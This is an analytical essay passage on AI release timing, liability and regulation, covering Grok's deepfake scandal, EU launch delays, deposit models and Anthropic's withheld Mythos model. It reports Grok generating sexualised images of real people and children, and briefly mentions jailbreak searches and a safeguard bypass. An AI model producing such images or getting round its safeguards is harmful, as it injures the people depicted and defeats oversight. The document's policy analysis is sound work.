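On January 8, three days after Ofcom contacted X, the company limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users. On January 14, two days after Ofcom opened its case, X announced that the account would no longer edit images of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images* says that the company "changed tack under pressure from European regulators". Nobody had fined X yet, so the prospect of a penalty, or the publicity, was enough to make it change the tool.

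Charging for the tool sharply reduced the number of images, but Virginia argues that it also made abusive ones profitable. Like a tax, the charge raised the price for users, but the money went to xAI instead of the government, so the company had a new reason to keep the feature.

The January restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website, where people could still make sexual content in private. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that British law let it investigate pictures shared on X, but not the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. So xAI restricted the tool where the regulator had more power. That fits the externality explanation, but the public images had also attracted far more attention, which could also explain why xAI acted there.

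A 2024 audit that Fontana and colleagues describe compares the two incentives more directly. X quickly removed nude images that researchers reported as copyright violations, but within three weeks it had removed none of those they reported as nonconsensual. X could evidently act fast when delay might cost it money. In the United States, a platform that ignores valid copyright notices can lose its legal protection and have to pay damages.

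Grok's improvement was incomplete. CCDH found that 29% of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still on X on January 15, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. In about 3% of the image conversations that Fontana and colleagues analysed from between February 19 and March 27, Grok still produced an intimate picture of a real person on request. That figure can't be compared with CCDH's 65%, which counted every sexualised image, whatever the user had asked for. No matching sample exists from before the restrictions, so nobody knows how far the rate fell. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit fakes were still on Grok's platform.

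### Are the users to blame?

X has blamed users from the start. Its safety account warned in early January that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. In July 2026 xAI sued a man in South Carolina for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. It was the company's first case against a user (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). At the time, xAI was also defending itself against lawsuits that argued the company was responsible.

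The company has a point, since these users chose to humiliate someone and many of them broke the law. Few people think a camera maker should pay when a customer takes an illegal photograph. A developer that had to pay for every misuse might also refuse harmless requests, such as one from a shop advertising swimwear.

Economists usually ask whose liability would prevent the most harm at the lowest cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called this party the cheapest cost avoider. The user may not be that party, even though he can prevent the harm for nothing by not asking for the picture. The threat of punishment deters him only if he thinks the police might find him, and finding anonymous people in dozens of countries is expensive. Many of them could not pay damages anyway.

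Suppose 100,000 people use a tool to make abusive images, and finding and prosecuting each person costs $2,000. Prosecuting a tenth of them would cost $20m and would happen only after the harm was done. If a filter that blocks most of the images beforehand costs $10m, including the inconvenience to people with legitimate requests, it is better to make the developer liable so that it installs the filter. If the filter cost $100m because it blocked many legitimate requests, prosecution might be better.

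A camera maker can't see what its customers photograph, but xAI's system received each request, made the picture and posted it from Grok's own account. The company could therefore check every image before anyone saw it. This contrast with a camera maker is weaker for a model that people download and run themselves, because the developer never sees their requests.

Data on repeat users partly support the company's side. Nine accounts were responsible for a fifth of the cases that Fontana and colleagues confirmed, and 170 for more than half. Suspending those accounts early would have helped, but X was best placed to do it. Suspensions also come too late for each user's first victim. The 1,526 cases involved 839 users, so even if X had banned each user after one abusive image, 839 of those images (55%) would still have appeared. The true proportion is probably lower, because the sample would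 have missed some of each user's earlier requests.

Users can still face prosecution if the developer is also liable. Making the developer liable leaves open how much it should pay. Choi and colleagues' model suggests charging a firm less than the full harm when its customers gain more than they pay, but few people would count the pleasure of humiliating someone as a gain worth protecting.

A tax might also be the wrong instrument. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) support taxes that make AI companies pay for the harm they cause, but think taxes may be poorly suited to violations of rights, such as loss of privacy. A company could continue the violations as long as it paid the tax. The European Union instead banned AI tools for undressing people, and the ban took effect in the first week of December 2026. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed a new rule when it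 could have enforced its existing ones.

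## Delayed launches in Europe: does legal risk hold products back?

AI companies launch the same products under different laws, which allows a rough test of the externality explanation. If developers release early because the harm falls on other people, a product should come out later where the law makes developers pay for that harm. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue for misusing personal data. The United States has no comparable federal law.

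Even a small chance of such a fine can justify waiting. Suppose a company with €250bn in yearly revenue would earn €50m by launching a chatbot in Europe three months sooner, but sees a 1% chance that this would bring the maximum fine of €10bn. The expected fine is €100m, so the company launches in the US and waits in Europe. Because the maximum depends on revenue and not on harm, the law can also delay a nearly harmless product.

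### Six launches compared

| Product | US launch | EU launch | Rule cited | What changed before the EU launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard | March 2023 | July 2023, nearly 4 months later | Data protection | More information and controls for users |
| Meta AI, a chatbot in Meta's apps | September 2023 | March 2025, 18 months later | Data protection | Text chat only, with a model not trained on European users' data |
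| Claude 3 Opus, on Anthropic's website | March 2024 | May 2024, 71 days later | Unclear | Nothing known |
| ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode | September 2024 | October 2024, 4 weeks later | Unclear | Nothing known |
| Llama 3.2's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text | September 2024 | Withheld from European developers | "Unpredictable" regulation | No launch |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | Spring 2025, 5 months later | Competition law | Nothing known |

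The delay of Google's chatbot Bard is the best documented. In June 2023 Google told the Irish Data Protection Commission, its main privacy regulator in the EU, that it meant to launch Bard that week. The regulator replied that it had seen neither a detailed briefing nor an impact assessment, which sets out the risks to people's personal data, according to Silicon Republic. Google postponed the launch until July 13. By then it had agreed to tell users more about how it used their data and to let them opt out of some uses, according to Akin Gump's *Google announced it would roll out its AI chatbot, Bard* (2023).

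The regulator's questions explain only the last month of the delay. Bloomberg Law's *Google’s AI Chatbot Bard Gets Belated European Release* (2023) reports that Google had already left the EU out of its launches for nearly three months, and that it attributed the wait to uncertainty about whether Bard complied with the GDPR. ChatGPT was available in most of Europe throughout this time. So Google left a large market to a rival because of a legal risk, even though it had rushed to announce Bard a day before Microsoft's event in February.

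Britain kept almost the same data protection law after leaving the EU, but Google launched Bard there in March 2023, at the same time as in the US. Almost three months later, in June, Britain's privacy regulator wrote to Google with the kind of questions a regulator might ask before a launch, about inaccurate personal data, complaints and use by children (ICO, 2023). The wording of the law seems to have mattered less than what Google expected the regulator to do.

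### How often Europe waits

GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* compares 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 combined cases to regulation, mostly data protection rules. Nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages.

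GovAI thinks the EU had more delays than Britain because its regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. Stricter enforcement fits the externality explanation, but slow guidance fits it less well, because a company waiting to learn what the law means is not weighing how much harm its product does.

Legal risk usually didn't delay a model, since 89% of the releases reached the EU at the same time as the US. Delays have also become rarer. GovAI found none among public releases in the first five months of 2026, perhaps because the companies had built up their legal departments or regulators had clarified the rules.

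By then Europeans had more reason to worry about American restrictions. GovAI notes that US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its models Fable and Mythos, the latter offered only to selected organisations. In May 2026, before these controls, European officials were planning to ask Anthropic for access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg Government's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Europe's own laws are therefore not always the reason it gets the most capable models late.

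### Did waiting make the products safer?

Bard's users got better privacy, but Google announced nothing to suggest that the delay made the chatbot more accurate or harder to misuse. Privacy questions also remained, and the Irish regulator later opened an inquiry into whether Google had properly assessed the risks of PaLM 2, the model behind Bard (GZERO Media, *Ireland sniffs around Google’s AI models*).

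Meta AI's delay in Europe protected people who might never use the chatbot. In June 2024 the Irish regulator asked Meta to postpone training its models on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta replied that without local data it could offer only a second-rate product, so it would not launch Meta AI in Europe for now. When it launched there in March 2025, it said it had not trained the model on European users' data. Two months later it began training on their public posts, after giving them a way to object. The people who gained this choice were mostly not users of the chatbot, so regulation partly corrected a small externality.

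The other delays did little for safety. Anthropic kept Claude 3 Opus off its European website for 71 days, but European software developers could use the same model from the first day, GovAI reports. If Anthropic had been worried about dangerous capabilities, it would have had to restrict developer access too. Meta's licence for its multimodal Llama models excluded companies and individuals based in the EU, but anyone elsewhere could download the files and pass them on. Criminals would be unlikely to respect the licence, so it mainly affected law-abiding European developers.

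Apple objected to a competition law, the EU's Digital Markets Act, which it said might force it to open its devices to rival products. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) thought it unclear how far this caused the delay. Legal pressure can also make a product worse without making it safer. In a survey covered by Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, a third of European developers at small technology companies had removed or downgraded features to comply with regulation. They did so largely because of data handling and safety checks, so some of the removed features may have been risky, but the survey doesn't show how many.

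Each delay also leaves Europeans without the product. In *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026), GovAI researcher John Lidiard says policymakers should take such delays into account when they design rules for AI. A three-month delay may not be worthwhile if it brings only a new privacy menu.

### Caution or bargaining?

Some companies may have held products back partly to put pressure on regulators. If customers complain about missing products, politicians may decide that the rules are too strict. Meta, the most outspoken company on this issue, blamed the "unpredictable" European regulatory environment when it withheld its multimodal models, and it campaigned for clearer rules. It also had the highest rate of delays in GovAI's data, about 26% in the EU.

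But Meta had good reason to be cautious. Its business depends on personal data, and the Irish regulator fined it a record €1.2bn in 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the US. Meta may have feared another fine and also exaggerated that fear to get the law changed.

A delay would look most like bargaining if the company launched the product unchanged as soon as regulators made concessions. This would not prove bargaining, because a cautious company would do the same if regulators confirmed that the product was legal. Internal messages about why the company waited would be better evidence, but none have become public for these launches.

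The delays show that companies respond to legal costs, as does X's decision to restrict Grok within days of hearing from Ofcom. But the delays don't show that a law could delay a dangerous model worldwide, because skipping one region for a few months costs a company far less than holding a model back everywhere, and its engineers can keep learning from users elsewhere.

### Why liability may fail

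The law works unusually well in data protection, because a regulator can ask for documents before anyone is harmed. Someone who sues for damages has to wait for the harm and then prove who caused it. A person who loses their savings to a fraudster may never learn that an AI model wrote the messages, let alone which model. If only one victim in five can prove a case, the developer pays for a fifth of the harm.

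Courts could make up for this by awarding five times the damages. The law can also make proof easier. A revised EU directive on defective products, due to apply to products sold after December 9, 2026, covers software and lets courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes it too hard to prove. But the directive is limited to harms such as injury and damaged property, and it won't help someone who can't identify the product.

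Higher damages don't add deterrence when the loss is more than the company is worth. If a firm worth $20bn sees a 1% chance of causing a $100bn disaster, the expected harm is $1bn, but the firm's own expected loss is only $200m, or 1% of its value. It would release the system for a gain of $500m even if the courts worked perfectly.

A global catastrophe might leave no courts and nobody to sue, so any payment meant to deter a company from risking one has to come before the release.

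Taxes can raise money before any harm occurs, and no victim has to prove anything. Faivre and Cen point out that governments already know how to collect them, and that the revenue could pay for the experts who oversee AI. But a tax needs something measurable, and while officials can read a data centre's electricity meter, nobody can measure how dangerous a model is. A tax on electricity would make companies save power and might persuade some to move their computing abroad, but it wouldn't give them a reason to test more carefully.

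### A penalty posted in advance

Tan proposes that developers deposit money before deploying a powerful system and lose the deposit if the system is unsafe. In his model, first published in December 2025, this could slow a race between two players.

Suppose a system is worth V if it works. The player who deploys first, the leader, pays a cost I. With probability π the system stays under control, and the follower then gets a share S of its value and the leader gets the rest. Otherwise there is a disaster that costs each player C. The expected payoffs are:

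- **Leader:** (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)C − I
- **Follower:** SπV − (1 − π)C

A player wants to deploy first once the leader's payoff is higher than the follower's. Both payoffs include the same expected loss from the disaster, (1 − π)C, so setting them equal cancels it and leaves (1 − 2S)πV = I. The lowest value at which a player wants to deploy first is therefore V* = I/[π(1 − 2S)]. With I = 10, π = 0.8 and S = 0.2, V* is 10/0.48, or about 20.8.

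If V is 30 and each player would lose 100 in a disaster, the leader expects to lose 10.8 and the follower 15.2. Each player therefore wants to deploy first, even though both would be better off if neither deployed. If each would lose 1,000 in a disaster instead, the leader expects to lose 190.8 and the follower 195.2. The gap is still 4.4, so neither player has any more reason to let the other go first.

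A deposit D changes this because only the leader can lose it. The leader's expected payoff falls by a further (1 − π)D, the follower's stays the same, and the threshold becomes:

V* = [I + (1 − π)D]/[π(1 − 2S)]

With a deposit of 50, the threshold is 20/0.48, or 41.7, which is twice as high as before. A player with a system worth 30 now prefers to wait.

A planner who cared about both players would count the harm from a disaster twice, once for each player. With C = 100, the planner would deploy only if V were above 62.5. A deposit of 100 raises the threshold to 62.5. Doubling the follower's share from 0.2 to 0.4 has the same effect without a deposit, because a developer then loses less by coming second. Tan suggests that developers could agree in advance to share their profits, which is known as a windfall clause.

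Tan's planner considers only the two players. If a disaster would also impose a loss of 1,000 on the rest of the world, the right threshold is 312.5, and the deposit would have to be 700. Tan accepts that no company or government could put up enough money for a catastrophe on that scale, but argues that a smaller deposit is still useful because any increase in the deposit raises the threshold.

His description of the deposit doesn't quite match his formula. In the text, a developer forfeits the deposit whenever it deploys without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing goes wrong. In the formula, it forfeits the deposit only if the system is unsafe, which has a 20% chance in the example. If an uncertified developer always lost its deposit of 50, the threshold would be 125 instead of 41.7.

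The certificate also works only if someone can tell a safe system from an unsafe one. Otherwise, the deposit becomes a flat charge for deploying any system and gives developers no reason to make theirs safer. Technical difficulty therefore limits what even a well-designed penalty can do.

Tan expects deposits to reduce the risk of human extinction too, arguing that the same faults would cause both survivable disasters and extinction. This is plausible for a system that fails often and visibly, but less so for the kind Carlsmith worries about, which behaves well until it can no longer be stopped.

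### The laws that now apply

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a legal safety standard for frontier models. Its rules for general-purpose AI have applied since August 2025, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026). Developers must document their models, give information to companies that build on them and follow copyright rules. Developers of models that used more than 10²⁵ calculations in training must also test them against deliberate attacks and report serious incidents.

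The European Commission could not enforce these rules until August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15m, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with €20bn in revenue, the maximum fine is €600m. That is more than most developers would gain from a few weeks' head start, but a 10% chance of paying it is an expected loss of only €60m. Losing access to the European market would probably deter developers more.

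Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may also apply to models that a developer uses only internally. That would make it harder to escape the rules by postponing a public launch. But the Act doesn't require a developer to get the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

Enforcement has begun slowly. In August the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 companies, its first regulatory step under the Act, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The requests followed hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found that many developers had not published the required summary of their training data.

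The EU has also postponed several duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act demands too much of such systems and that the EU has only gained time. The postponement doesn't cover the rules for frontier models.

Qi treats the Act as a real-world example of a minimum quality standard, but sees two weaknesses. First, the bodies writing the detailed technical standards have repeatedly missed their deadlines, and a standard that nobody can define precisely may only delay launches, as the GDPR did for some products. Second, the Act applies only in the EU, so a developer can release a model elsewhere first.

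US states require less of AI developers. California's governor vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have imposed safety requirements on frontier developers. The law that replaced it, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. The state can fine them up to $1m per violation, according to AgentScout's *AI Governance Gap Widens*. Even at the maximum fine, a developer that would gain $500m by releasing three months sooner would need to commit 500 violations to lose that gain.

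California can also fine a developer that breaks its own safety framework, which makes a voluntary promise legally binding. However, the developer writes the framework and can usually change an inconvenient promise before breaking it. New York passed a similar law, amended in March 2026, that is due to take effect in January 2027.

The US federal government may have more influence over release dates than the states do. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a June 2026 executive order set up a standing federal process for reviewing frontier models before release. Such a review could find safety faults, but a government may also hold a model back to keep it from foreign rivals, which would not make the model safer for Americans.

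None of these laws is known to have delayed a frontier model on safety grounds. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release by May 2026, but its data end before the Commission could impose fines. The researchers warned that enforcement could create new barriers (Figueiredo, 2026). In late September, less than two months after enforcement began, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Egypt Independent, 2026). Fear of the new EU powers might have contributed, but the timing alone is poor evidence of that.

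## Anthropic in 2026: a pause promise dropped and a model withheld

A developer can promise to wait even where the law doesn't require it. Anthropic withdrew its own promise, the best-known of this kind, on February 24, 2026. Six weeks later it announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model so far, and withheld it from the public, although neither the law nor its own policy required it to.

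### The old promise and the new one

Anthropic first published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It listed dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards a model would need once it had them. If the models' capabilities were advancing faster than the safeguards, the policy required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer). GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says the promise also covered deployment.

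Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the third version, has no such rule. The company still promises some safeguards whatever its rivals do, including its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. It now recommends that the whole industry adopt the stricter measures it thinks would keep the risk of catastrophe low, but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

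Anthropic still promises to delay highly capable models in some cases. These are models that can compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the model is safe, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has made it safe, it will wait until its own is at least as safe as theirs. It has not promised to delay if several companies are equally advanced and one of them is careless about safety.

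Anthropic replaced the pause promise with a requirement to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Its chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether to go ahead with a model. If their argument depends heavily on the risks that other companies pose anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, must also approve the decision. That makes it harder for management to use rivals as an excuse. But the board can also change the policy, and Anthropic lists three further revisions by May 26, 2026.

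### Would stopping alone have helped?

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argued that stopping alone would help nobody. He told *Time* it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reports. According to the policy, if one careful developer stops, careless ones set the pace, and the developer that stopped can no longer do safety research on the strongest models.

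This doesn't follow just because rivals exist. Suppose four developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster. The total risk is 3.9%, and if one of them stops, it falls to 3.0%. Stopping alone fails to reduce the total risk only if it raises the other three developers' chances to at least about 1.33% each.

That could happen, because customers who left Anthropic would give its rivals more money to grow. But Anthropic has published no estimate of the effect, and it has a commercial interest in believing the effect is large. The model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggests the opposite, because in it a firm that credibly promises to go slowly leads its competitors to slow down too. Anthropic also concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", and it gave up the promise before finding out what a pause would do.

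When Anthropic (2026) announced the change, it blamed the state of safety testing as well as competition. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and stronger models exist by the time such trials end.

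Some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. The research organisation RAND says that protecting a model's files from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from government agencies. Under the old policy, a technical problem that nobody could solve might have stopped Anthropic indefinitely while its rivals continued. The company says it could have avoided this by defining the later safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but that this would have defeated the purpose.

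Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, and that some now consider any AI company's safety promises worthless. He asks, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" California's law does little to prevent a revision like Anthropic's, because developers write their own frameworks.

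Anthropic's own account suggests that the old promise did some good. To meet the promise's requirements, the company built classifiers, which are separate AI systems that read requests and answers and block dangerous ones. It put its stricter safeguards into effect in May 2025, at what it calls a reasonable cost. It might have built the classifiers anyway, but it says the policy made staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching.

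### OpenAI's clause on rivals

Ten months earlier, OpenAI had made its own safety rules depend on what its rivals do. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a model with a highly dangerous capability needs sufficient safeguards before release. If a rival develops or releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival.

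The reasoning is that if criminals can already get dangerous help from one company's model, a second model offering the same help adds little risk. But being "more protective than the rival" requires little if the rival has almost no protection. And, as Carlsmith points out, small risks from many developers add up.

OpenAI and Anthropic both take rivals into account, but they treat uncertainty about those rivals differently. The table compares what each company's policy requires when a highly capable model's safeguards aren't ready.

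| What the developer knows | Anthropic before February 2026 | Anthropic since | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is far ahead | Pause | Delay until the lead is gone | No release |
| All its close rivals are careful | Pause | Delay until as safe as they are | No release |
| A close rival is careless | Pause | Free to continue | May lower its requirements |
| It can't tell what close rivals are doing | Pause | Free to continue | No release |

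The last row probably matters most, because companies usually know little about each other's unreleased models. OpenAI needs proof that a rival is careless before it can relax, whereas Anthropic has to wait only if there is proof that its rivals are careful or far behind. OpenAI's rule is therefore stricter as written, though the company's advisers also consider the risk from other companies' models when they judge whether safeguards are sufficient.

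### When a promise to pause can hold

A promise to pause regardless of what rivals do is easy to check, because outsiders only need to watch one company. But that company bears the whole cost of keeping it. Suppose a company would lose $2bn of business by pausing alone for three months, while breaking its promise would cost it $1bn in lost trust, staff and customers. It would then break the promise, or revise it beforehand. It would keep the promise if a court could fine it $3bn for breaking it, or if it were so far ahead of its rivals that a pause cost it only $0.5bn.

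Suppose two firms each promise to pause for three months as long as the other does, and a joint pause costs each of them only $0.2bn. Either could gain about $2bn by secretly working through the pause. But if the other firm would notice within two weeks and resume work, cheating would bring in only two weeks of extra business, worth about $0.3bn, and save at most $0.2bn. The total gain of at most about $0.5bn is less than the $1bn cost of breaking the promise, so both firms keep it.

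A promise that depends on what rivals do is therefore easier to keep, but companies need a way to check on each other. Otherwise, they can all keep waiting for evidence about the others without any of them pausing or breaking its promise.

### The model Anthropic kept back

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, the day the new policy took effect. For the first time, the company had spent 24 hours checking a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model could, without human help, find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write programs to exploit them. This skill is useful both to people who fix such flaws and to criminals.

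Anthropic announced the model on April 7 and gave about 50 organisations access for defensive security work only, under a programme it called Project Glasswing. The organisations included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic*.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 24 | Anthropic's staff start using an early version |
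| April 7 | About 50 organisations have access to Mythos Preview |
| June 2 | Anthropic adds about 150 more, in over 15 countries |
| June 9 | The public gets Fable 5, and existing partners get Mythos 5 |
| June 12 | Anthropic suspends both after a US export-control order |
| By July 1 | The US relaxes the controls, and Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| September 1 | The public gets Fable 5.1 |

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the two are the same model with different safeguards. When Fable's classifiers detect a request about hacking, or most requests about biology and chemistry, an older and weaker model answers instead. This happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. The classifiers also look for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Anthropic admits that they sometimes catch harmless requests, and says it accepted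 this to release the model sooner. Mythos 5 has no such classifier for security work. Anthropic kept this division in the next version, where only vetted organisations can use Mythos 5.1, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*.

So the public waited nine weeks for a model of this strength, and still can't use its full hacking ability.

### What the delay achieved

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May 22 Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version.

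Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By its own count, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). It estimated that 530 of these were serious, and maintainers had fixed only 75 of those, or 14%. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. Software makers usually get 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder publishes it, so many fixes were still to come. But Anthropic released Fable 5 only 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview. If it had released the full hacking ability then, criminals could have used it to look for flaws that defenders had found but not yet fixed.

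The delay also gave Anthropic time to build the filters, which extended the classifiers it had developed under the old policy. It is less clear that the filters were ready. On June 2, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) stated that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough for a general release. A week later, Anthropic declared its own safeguards robust enough. Outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that switches off all of a model's safeguards, and had not found one. But Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test.

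Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict access. devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public* attributes the order to a reported way around the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the problem was "relatively simple" and that public models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could already do the same. Fortune (2026) reports that the government relaxed the controls after two weeks of work with the company. If Anthropic was right, the bypass was minor, but rivals' customers already had some of the ability that its filters were meant to block.

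Nobody can count the attacks that the delay prevented. An unfiltered release in April would still probably have been early in the sense used here, because the filters took only about two months to build and stolen data can't be recalled once a criminal has a copy. The delay also kept a better general-purpose model from the public for nine weeks, though people could still use Anthropic's earlier ones.

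### Costly restraint or good business?

Anthropic hasn't published how much it gave up in sales. Its lead reduced the loss. In June it expected other companies to need another 6 to 12 months to match Mythos Preview, so it could wait nine weeks with little fear of losing customers to an equally good model. Dafoe's account of competitive pressure predicts this, since a firm that is far ahead gains little from rushing. We therefore can't tell from this case what Anthropic would have done if a rival had been only a week behind.

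The restriction might have made the model more valuable by making it scarce. Mythos Preview reportedly cost $125 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one), compared with $50 for Fable 5. But mythos.one also reports that Anthropic gave its partners $100m in free credits. A company that wanted to profit from scarcity could have charged everyone a high price without limiting use to security work.

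Anthropic's reputation probably benefited. Investors valued the company at $380bn in February and $965bn by June, although its sales were also growing very fast. Outsiders confirmed the model's abilities, so the warning was more than publicity. Britain's AI Security Institute found that it was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks. Willison (2026) judged in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the software industry needed the time.

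A shortage of computing power may have made it easier to decide to withhold Mythos Preview. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it included the model in ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks and said it would extend this "if capacity allows". If the company was that short of computing power in June, it would have struggled to serve everyone in April. But it could have rationed Mythos Preview by price, as it planned to do with Fable 5. A shortage also doesn't explain why the partners could use the model only for defence.

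Legal caution is harder to assess. No published document shows that Anthropic feared lawsuits, but it consulted the US government throughout, and the June order showed how quickly the government could take a model off the market.

Anthropic also had business ties with many of the likely victims. Amazon had committed about $8bn to Anthropic, and Amazon's cloud division was among the first partners. A wave of attacks on Amazon, Google and Microsoft would have hurt an investor and other companies Anthropic works with. The women in Grok's pictures had no such leverage over xAI. Some of the harm from Mythos Preview would therefore have fallen on Anthropic itself rather than being an externality. This gave the company a selfish reason to be careful, though it may also have been concerned for everyone else.

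Anthropic does sometimes accept losses that are hard to explain as marketing. Dubach (2026) argues in *Two Anthropics* that safety now constrains the company more than it helps it compete, and describes its dispute with the US Department of Defense. Anthropic refused to let the department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic had to go to court. The dispute shows some willingness to lose business over a principle, but that principle concerned how a customer used a model, not when to release one.

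Under the new policy, Anthropic could have released Mythos Preview, because it had concluded that the model fell short of "highly capable" and its list of catastrophic risks didn't include cyberattacks as a separate category. Holding the model back was voluntary, and the company could have reversed that decision at any time. A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, argues that the company missed the new policy's deadline for explaining how the model changed its assessment of risk. The dispute is about when the model counted as publicly deployed.

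### A call for a slowdown, days after a stock-market filing

On June 1, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially filed draft papers to sell shares to the public. Three days later it published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They wrote that Claude now produced more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its systems, and that AI might eventually design its own successors, which could increase the risk of people losing control of it.

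Favaro and Clark thought the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. Anthropic expected to use that option if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. They wrote that a pause by one company would change who was in front but accomplish much less than a joint pause. They admitted that no system yet exists for checking whether developers have stopped, and that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. The headline of *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) says Anthropic urged a global pause, which goes further than the statement did.

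The timing made people suspicious. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) recalls a long-standing accusation of "doom marketing", in which a company advertises its products by warning how powerful they are. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) questioned the short gap between the filing and the statement. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said that he did not think the statement was "a genuine call to slow down", and that there was no chance of a slowdown anyway.

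Clark denied the charge in a BBC interview, *We need to stop AI developing without humans, says Anthropic co-founder*. He said the aim was to "tell the world what we're seeing inside these companies", not to improve the company's standing with customers.

The dates alone can't settle this. A warning that AI will soon build itself may attract investors, but an announcement that the company might stop developing its main product could put them off. A joint pause would suit Anthropic better than most developers, because it would keep Anthropic near the front of the race. The offer also required nothing of Anthropic at the time, since it had to slow down only if its rivals did, and nobody could verify whether they had.

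Support for rules that would bind Anthropic is better evidence of sincerity. That June, its chief executive, Amodei, called in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for compulsory outside testing of the largest models and for a government power to block or reverse their release. In September he again discussed slowing down. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that an agency with this power would make models wait for approval and put American companies at a disadvantage against China (Fortune, 2026). Compulsory tests would delay Anthropic's models too, although a rich company can afford the tests more easily than a small rival can.

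Five days after the statement, Anthropic released Fable 5, the most capable model it had offered the public. The release did not break a promise, because no other developer had agreed to slow down.

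## GPT-6 Astra and the version OpenAI held back, 2026

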